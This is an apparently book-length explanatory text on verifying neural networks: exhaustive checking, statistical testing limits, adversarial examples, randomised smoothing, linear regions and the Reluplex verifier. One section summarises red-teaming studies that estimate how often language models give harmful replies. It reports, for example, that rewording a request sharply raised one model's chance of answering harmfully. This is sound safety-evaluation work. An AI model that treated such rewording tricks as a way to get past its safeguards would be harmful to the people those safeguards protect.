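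They then compressed the tables without loss, using binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, with identical parts stored only once. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and checking every entry confirmed that the generated code reproduced the table. The diagrams also make properties quick to check, because a program can combine a table's diagram with a diagram of the property and test whether any violating state remains.

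Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks, and four of them fail on at least one of the tables. Boniol and colleagues confirmed that the counterexamples are real table entries. Some of these four properties had held on the networks that Katz and colleagues examined, so a network can satisfy a property even when the table it imitates violates it. Exhaustive checking cannot show whether the table or the property is wrong.

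The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, so they cannot combine scores from several intruders as the original table can. Other engineers keep the networks and add the parts of the table that cover inputs where the networks are unreliable. This combination, called a safety net, needs at least 65 megabytes per table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies this approach on open-source networks for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

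### A transformer that can be run on everything

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 151 very small transformers whose tokens are whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each was trained to read four numbers and return the largest. Gross and colleagues ran every model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The models were right on 99.92% of them on average, which leaves about 13,000 mistakes per model. Because the runs cover every sequence, they prove each model's exact accuracy. Four was the longest sequence length for which Gross and colleagues had enough computing power to do this.

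They also looked for shorter proofs that use what the model does internally. A transformer weights each token using a mechanism called attention. In these models, a number receives on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less. The model then copies the numbers it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest.

The first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Gross and colleagues proved that this kind of model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, to cover the sequence 9, 4, 7, 2, it is enough to check sequences such as 9, 4, 4, 2 and 9, 7, 7, 2, including their reorderings. To save more work, the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers.

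The shortest proofs also group many of the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group. The table gives the average results, where v is the number of possible tokens.

| Proof | Growth with v | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | v³ | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
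| Group the smaller numbers | v² | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is the same in every row, but the proofs that take less computation guarantee less of it. Each simplification introduces a small error, and the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the model's matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

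*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found the same trade-off in follow-up work on 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and checking all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds. A proof based on the networks' structure took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. At this size the time saved hardly matters. The shorter proof is mainly a test of whether the researchers have understood the network, since a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes the related criticism that exhaustive checking gives little insight into how a network works.

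*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes an attempt to produce such proofs automatically for a small language model that writes children's stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with one shared set of features. The guarantees are tight enough to be useful for some individual layers, but still too loose for the whole model.

### A rule of thumb

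Exhaustive checking is feasible when kⁿ, the number of combinations for n inputs with k values each, is smaller than the number of runs available. Jia and Rinard's large network handled about a million inputs a second on one processor core, which comes to 8.64 × 10¹⁰ runs a day. That is enough for the following grids:

| Number of inputs | Most values per input in one day |
|---|---|
| 2 | 293,938 |
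| 5 | 153 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 3 |
| 36 | 2 |

A controller with five inputs can easily be checked on every input if its designers can accept rounded readings. A transformer that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 3 million years.

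## What can a large sample of inputs establish?

A random sample of inputs can put an upper limit on how often a network fails, but it cannot prove that the network never fails. The number of tests needed to establish a given limit does not depend on how many possible inputs there are.

Suppose a tester independently draws n inputs from the source that will supply them in real use, and the network handles all of them correctly. A network that fails on a fraction p of inputs from that source has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. This chance is below 5% whenever p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.299%, and a million give about 0.0003%.

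The 95% means that a tester who applies the rule to many networks will, on average, wrongly pass at most one in 20 of those whose failure rate is above the limit. The result applies only to the network tested. If developers find a failure and retrain, they have a new network and must start counting again with fresh inputs.

When some tests fail, the tester can estimate the failure rate instead. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that 18,445 random inputs are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the general rule that a number of tests proportional to 1/ε² is enough for an error of ε. This estimate doesn't show whether an attacker could change the network's answer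 near each test input, and checking that requires further runs around each input.

### One failure in a billion hours

Under the 3/n limit, a very low failure rate takes a very long time to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, a tester needs 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

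In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. They considered a test that should reject a good system at most 5% of the time and accept one that is ten times worse at most 1% of the time. The test has to continue until there have been three failures, which would take 342 years on average with 10,000 copies running at once.

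Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the test, such as extrapolating from the bugs that developers have already fixed. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as developers removed six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

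Another approach is to write three versions of a program separately and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them would fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Neural networks also fail together. Papernot (2018) points out in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that different models share many of their errors, so an input that fools one is likely to fool another.

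Running the tests faster than real time helps more with small neural networks than it did with the software of 1993. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 36,000 inputs an hour, so 3 × 10⁹ hours correspond to about 10¹⁴ inputs. At a million runs a second, which Jia and Rinard reached with a small aircraft network, one processor core would take 3.4 years, and 100 cores would take less than two weeks. But nobody has 342,000 years of recorded flights, so the inputs would have to come from a simulator, and the limit would apply to simulated flights. The tester would also need a way to decide whether each of the 10¹⁴ answers is correct.

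Engineers who certify software have long accepted these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

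### The source of the inputs

A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so its failure rate depends on where the inputs come from as well as on the network. Butler and Finelli make the same point about ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect but appears to fail at random because of the environment that supplies its inputs. The 3/n limit therefore depends on two assumptions.

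First, the test inputs must match the inputs in real use. Papernot gives the example of a model that an insurer uses to sort people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. If the model receives the records of someone whose only complaint is nearsightedness, it still has to choose one of these classes. Even perfect results on patients from the original groups would not reveal this problem.

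Second, the limit holds only if nobody chooses inputs to make the network fail. An attacker who searches for bad inputs may find them however rare they are among ordinary ones. Even if a network fails on at most three in a million ordinary inputs, every test picture could have a counterexample close to it. Szegedy and colleagues found roughly this pattern of nearby counterexamples in image classifiers.

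### A neuron that random inputs never switch on

A single ReLU neuron shows how large the gap between random and chosen inputs can be. It adds 784 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 744.8:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₈₄ − 744.8)

The neuron switches on only if the average input is above 0.95. If a tester draws every input at random between 0 and 1, the average should be close to 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it exceeds 0.95 is at most exp(−2 × 784 × 0.45²), which is below 10⁻¹³⁷.

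Anyone who reads the weights can immediately find an input that switches the neuron on. The sum inside the neuron rises with every pixel value, so following its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest, leads to the white picture, where all 784 values are 1 and the neuron outputs 39.2. The search has to follow the sum rather than the output, because the output is flat at zero wherever the neuron is off. If a digit classifier added this output to its score for the digit 3, it could pass any feasible number of random tests and still classify a white picture as a 3.

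Small changes to a picture follow similar geometry. Suppose the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to a picture and lies at a distance r. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a change of size r to reach it. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random change's length is perpendicular to the boundary, so a random change must be about √d times as long to cross. That is 28 times for 784 pixels and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved in 2016 that this relation holds approximately for any classifier whose boundaries curve only gently. The relation explains why the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues withstood strong random noise but not much weaker, carefully chosen changes.

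A very low error rate does not mean that errors are far from typical inputs either. "Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) showed this with an artificial task in which the right answer is known for every point. A network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on millions of random points, yet a gradient search along the spheres found points that it misclassified.

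"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier gets a small fixed fraction of a sphere in d dimensions wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most proportional to 1/√d. For an error rate of one in a million in 500 dimensions, that distance is at most about 0.2 on a sphere of radius 1, where two random points are typically 1.4 apart. So even if testing establishes that a classifier's error rate is one in a million, almost every input may still be close to an error.

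### Excluding a single bad input

The neuron's failures are easy to find by looking inside the network. Finding failures from outputs alone is much harder, even when the input set is finite. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an ordinary program that fails only on the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. A random 32-bit input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being that number.

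Suppose the input set has N members and at most one of them is bad. After q runs without a failure, any of the remaining N − q inputs could still be the bad one. To rule out a bad input, the tester has to run all N. Even a 95% chance of finding the bad input, wherever it is, requires running 95% of them. A quantum computer could find it in about √N steps, and mathematicians have proved that it cannot do much better. For the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, that is still about 10²⁵⁰ steps.

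This argument is consistent with the 3/n limit. A billion clean tests show that at most about three prompts in a billion cause a failure. One bad prompt in 10⁵⁰⁰ is far below that rate, so the tests can't show whether it exists.

The argument no longer applies when a tester has access to the weights, but the search can still be hard. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit code. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code. A tester could read every weight of such a model and still be unable to find an input that triggers a particular output. Estimating how often that output occurs is easy, though, because the codes behave like random numbers and each has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Researchers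 also deliberately hide counterexamples in networks to test whether verifiers miss them.

### Directed search and neuron coverage

Directed searches use the result of each run to choose the next input, and they find failures that random tests miss. The program in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) uses the property being tested to guide its search. If the property requires one score to stay below another, the program looks for inputs that make the first score as large as possible. It draws random inputs from the allowed range, keeps the ones that score highest, narrows the range around them and repeats.

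Das and Mohalik tested a search for counterexamples on the 45 aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues, with ten properties. The search found a counterexample in every case that verifiers reported as unsafe, and in most of these it was faster than the verifiers nnenum and Neurify. But when it ends without a counterexample, the user cannot tell whether the property holds or the search missed one. Das and Mohalik recommend running the search first, then using a verifier that can prove properties on the remaining cases.

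Gradient attacks on image classifiers have the same limitation, and sample-based statistical estimates do not remove it. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) discusses a method that estimates a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The estimate was often larger than the distance at which an attack had already found one, so in those cases it was not a valid lower limit.

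Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, and Pei and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks. For most of the networks they examined, a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input.

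The tool DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and uses gradients to search for inputs that make the networks disagree and activate neurons that earlier inputs did not. If two networks give different answers, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, DeepXplore found thousands of errors, averaging one a second on a laptop. In one case, a network for self-driving cars correctly turned left on one picture of a road, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

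Tests with high coverage can still miss errors. The two-neuron network with the tent added has five ReLU neurons. At the input (1, 0), the sums inside them are 1, 1, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, so every neuron is on and this single test reaches 100% neuron coverage. The output there is 2, which satisfies the property y < 2.5, but the network violates the property at (0.95, 0), where only three of the five neurons are on. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that have been on in at least one test, so it does not depend on which neurons were on together.

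Neuron coverage can also be a poor guide for choosing tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that test sets built for higher coverage found fewer errors and contained inputs that were less natural. The errors DeepXplore found are real, but it may have found them mainly by searching for inputs on which networks disagree.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee for a whole ball of inputs if the tester changes the classifier. Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify a picture, g makes many noisy copies by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise.

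Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the basic theorem in 2019. If f returns class A for at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of a picture, and p is more than one half, then g returns A for every picture within a Euclidean distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the guarantee covers all changes of size up to 0.58.

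The theorem works because a small shift of the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how far the share of A can drop. The drop is largest when f gives A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift and another class on the other side. Even then, a shift of size r lowers the share of A only from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). The proof does not depend on the internal structure of f, so it applies to networks of any size.

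The tester cannot know p exactly and has to estimate a lower limit for it from samples. Suppose f returns A for all of 100,000 noisy copies. By the same reasoning as in the 3/n rule, but with a 0.1% risk of error instead of 5%, p is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. The certified radius is then 3.8σ, the largest that any picture can get with this many samples and this risk of error, however good f is. Using 10,000 times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 5.7σ.

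The certificate applies only to g, so f may still have adversarial examples near the same picture. Anyone who wants the protection has to use g, and each answer from g takes many runs of f. Because those answers are estimated from samples, there is a small chance that the program returns the wrong class or declines to answer.

More noise extends the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of Euclidean size up to 0.5, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

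A perturbation of Euclidean size 0.5 is small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. An attacker who changes all the values equally can alter each by only 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level. Covering the perturbation ball with ε = 8/255 would need a Euclidean radius of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2.

| Pictures | Colour values | Radius needed to cover ε = 8/255 | Least noise σ with 100,000 samples |
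|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, makes a picture almost unrecognisable. Blum and colleagues proved in 2020 that other kinds of random noise have the same problem, because the amount needed for a fixed ε grows with the number of pixels whatever the distribution. The result holds however the classifier is trained. Smoothing is useful for certifying small Euclidean changes on networks too large to analyse by other means, but it cannot certify a ball of ε = 8/255 around a large photograph.

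### Harmful replies from language models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many safe replies and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by giving five models 313 harmful requests and using another model to judge the replies. For each request, the researchers first took the reply each model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token, and then drew 10,000 random replies.

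| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one predictable reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing Olmo-3-7B with one reply per request would have made it look almost perfectly safe. Companies answer billions of requests a day, so they need to know about failures that are too rare to appear in a normal evaluation.

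In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small evaluation to a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests how these probabilities grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the top score rises by a fixed amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

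Suppose the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻³. The logarithm of the probability has halved, and the method assumes that it halves again with each factor of ten. The forecast is about 3% for the top one in 10,000 queries and 18% for the top one in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries might have seen no harmful reply, but could expect some among 100,000.

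Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little computation. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of that answer among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

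Like the 3/n limit, these forecasts assume that the evaluation queries come from the same source as the deployment queries and that users don't adapt their queries to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues state both assumptions. They tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, so a forecast for billions of queries would depend on the line staying straight well beyond that range.

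### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Forecasts like these need the elicitation probability of each query, and measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ by repeated sampling takes millions of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They make harmful replies more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activity, then draw replies from this altered model. They weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

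For instance, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered one does so once in ten. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. If each of these was 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 10⁻⁴. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of replies for a comparable estimate. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method needs access to the model's weights, and its accuracy is limited by that of the judge that labels the replies.

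In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) go further by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could check the true values most reliably, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, even with training included. On the smaller model, with 128 replies per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

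In importance sampling, the altered model may produce some kinds of failure often and others hardly at all. If the original model sometimes fails in one of the ways the altered model rarely does, the sample will probably not contain that failure, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. They penalise the altered model for moving too far from the original, which reduces the risk but cannot rule it out.

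Wu and Hilton study a different probability, the chance that a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. Only the input is random. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true values by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each of eight types of text. Their estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

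Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the token and reweight them, as in importance sampling. Another splits the model's last-layer activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and combines parts from different inputs, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. This method doesn't need to find an input that triggers the token. The search methods were more accurate, but they fail when triggering inputs are too hard to find, as with the SHA-256 model.

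Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this happens in ordinary small transformers too. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. They propose splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones, as earlier researchers had done for image classifiers. A program first estimates how often the token's score passes a low threshold. It then concentrates on the cases that passed and estimates what fraction of them pass a higher one, and so on. Nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each multiply to a probability of 10⁻⁹.

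Their method was more accurate when over- and underestimates counted about equally, but the recombination method often did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the estimate that errs on the high side. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to replies in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. This approach repeatedly shifts sampling towards partly written replies that look likely to end in the rare event, and it requires no extra training.

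All these estimates depend on the prompts or input source the tester chose. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training. Changing one request from a question about making someone "feel inferior" to one about ways to "belittle" them raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A tester who saw only the first estimate would have been justified in ignoring the request, although an ordinary user could easily have typed the second version.

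## How can infinitely many inputs be reduced to finitely many cases?

A network of ReLU neurons divides its input space into finitely many parts and computes a linear function on each. A computer can find the exact maximum of a linear function over such a part without trying individual inputs. A verifier can therefore prove a property for infinitely many inputs by checking the parts one at a time.

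The parts come from the neurons' on-off behaviour. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise, and an input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Among inputs with the same pattern, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

### The two-neuron network in four cases

The network y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) has two neurons and so four patterns. On the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, each pattern covers one triangle, and the four triangles meet at the centre.

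| First neuron | Second neuron | Corners of the triangle | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on a triangle is largest at one of the corners, so evaluating it at the three corners gives its maximum in each case. The output never exceeds 2, so y < 2.5 for every point in the square. Points on the border between two triangles need no separate check, because both formulas give the same value there.

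Maximizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a standard problem called a linear program. With many inputs, a region can have far too many corners to list, but the simplex method moves from one corner to a better one and usually needs few steps. Other algorithms guarantee a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Linear programs with 784 inputs are routine to solve.

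The case analysis also detects the narrow tent that the 441 grid runs missed. The network with the tent has five neurons, so 32 patterns are possible, but only 13 occur in the square. Its three extra neurons switch on at x1 = 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, so the last can't be on while the first is off. Solving one linear program for each of the 13 patterns gives a largest output of 2.95, at (0.95, 1) and (0.95, −1), so the property y < 2.5 fails.

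### Regions in deeper networks

While the on/off pattern of the earlier layers stays the same, their outputs and the sums in the next layer are linear functions of the network's input. Suppose the two-neuron network feeds a third neuron, max(0, y − 1). The third neuron switches on at x1 = 0.5 where both earlier neurons are on, and along the line x1 + x2 = 1 where only the first is on. Its boundary therefore runs from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.5, −0.5), and then to (0, −1).

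The boundary bends, but each region has flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern always form a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. One linear inequality per neuron describes the set, so these inequalities can serve as the constraints of a linear program.

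A set of inputs that share one activation pattern is called a linear region, though not all researchers use the term this way. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) compares several definitions that are not equivalent. For example, when a whole layer is off, the network's output is the same for many patterns of the earlier layers, and some researchers count all of these patterns as one region.

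### How many regions there can be

With two inputs and one layer, each neuron's boundary is a straight line. A new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses, so n lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 50 neurons that is 1,276. With more inputs the formula gains further terms, each of which counts the ways to choose a certain number of neurons. For 50 neurons and five inputs, the terms for choosing zero to five neurons are

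1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936.

A computer that solves 1,000 linear programs a second would finish in 40 minutes. If the same 50 neurons have 50 or more inputs, all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) patterns can occur, and the same computer would need about 36,000 years. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) used this count to show that, for networks with one hidden layer, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but exponentially with the number of inputs.

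Adding layers can multiply the number of regions. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and the two-neuron function max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2). It rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so it folds the interval in half. If the next layer applies the same function to the result, the output goes up and down twice. Ten such layers use 20 neurons and produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces, whereas 20 neurons in one layer produce at most 21. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) generalises this folding to many inputs and shows that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

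Each aircraft network that Katz and colleagues verified has six layers of 50 neurons. Its 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, although most of them cannot occur with only five inputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound that multiplies the one-layer counts, which gives at most 2,369,936⁶ regions, or about 2 × 10³⁸. The folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues gives at least 2 × 10³¹ regions for some network of this shape. A verifier may therefore be unable to visit every region, even with only five inputs.

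### How many regions trained networks have

Trained networks rarely come near these maxima. Hanin and Rolnick found that when the total number of neurons, N, is much larger than the number of inputs, d, networks with random weights have about Nᵈ/d! regions on average, regardless of depth. For a neuron to create many regions, its sum has to cross zero repeatedly as the input changes, which requires steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Random weights seldom produce such slopes, and ordinary training does not seem to either.

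Their proof covers random weights and extends to trained ones only if the slopes and biases stay within limits, so they checked trained networks by experiment. In one test, a network with 96 neurons was trained to memorise random labels for points in the plane, which is easier with many regions. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. Training increased the number of regions, but only by a small factor.

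In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted every region of small networks trained to sort points into three clusters. The table gives their averages for networks with five inputs and layers of 16 neurons, next to the values from the formula.

| Hidden layers | Possible patterns | N⁵/5! | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 8,738 | 6,885 |
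| 2 | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 279,620 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 million | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8.9 million | 5.03 million |

To find the regions, Gaines and Bi start from one region and solve a linear program for each neuron to see whether its boundary forms a side of that region. If it does, switching that neuron gives the pattern of a neighbouring region, which they add to the queue of regions to search. For a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained to predict house prices, they stopped after 8 million regions, before the search was complete.

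For an aircraft network, the formula gives 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion regions. At one linear program per neuron and region, the same search would take 6 × 10¹² programs, or nearly 200 years at 1,000 a second. The formula doesn't reduce the number of cases for image classifiers, because a network with fewer neurons than inputs can have all 2ᴺ patterns even with random weights.

Checking a property over a small input set involves only the regions that overlap the set. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are on throughout the perturbation ball with ε = 0.1 around (0.5, 0), so a single linear program shows that y is at most 1.2 there. Larger input sets usually overlap too many regions to visit one by one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that no method can do much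 better in the worst case, but practical verifiers often rule out many regions together.

### Reluplex

We can prove y < 2.5 on the square by checking only one of the four cases. Suppose some input gives y ≥ 2.5. Neither neuron can output more than 2, so each must contribute at least 0.5, which means both are on. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2, contradicting the assumption.

Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, combines deductions of this kind with the simplex method. It treats each neuron as two variables, one for the sum and one for the output, and at first lets them disagree. A small example from their paper has one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs are added. The question is whether the result can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

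1. It sets every variable to 0. The result is then too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The result is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's sum is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
4. The sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5 and the second neuron's sum becomes −0.5. Everything now agrees, and x = 0.5 answers the question.

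Reluplex found this answer without deciding in advance which neurons were on. Sometimes the repairs repeat in a cycle, because fixing one neuron breaks another. After repairing the same neuron five times, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the neuron is on and one where it is off. Each split can tighten the limits on other variables, which often determines whether further neurons are on or off. Katz and colleagues report that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the rest.

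Reluplex was tested on ten properties, some on one network and others on as many as 45, for a total of 171 combinations. It proved 130 of them, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The recorded running times add up to about ten days. The hardest property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks with about 1.5 million splits in total, and failed to finish on the other four. The average nesting depth of the splits never exceeded 69, although each network has 300 neurons.

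General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on eight simpler questions about two of the networks. Reluplex answered each question in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three within a second but had not answered the other five after four hours. Two solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints answered two questions each, and two others of the same kind answered none.

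These results date from 2017, when earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Other verifiers have since become much faster, but the approach is still in use. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

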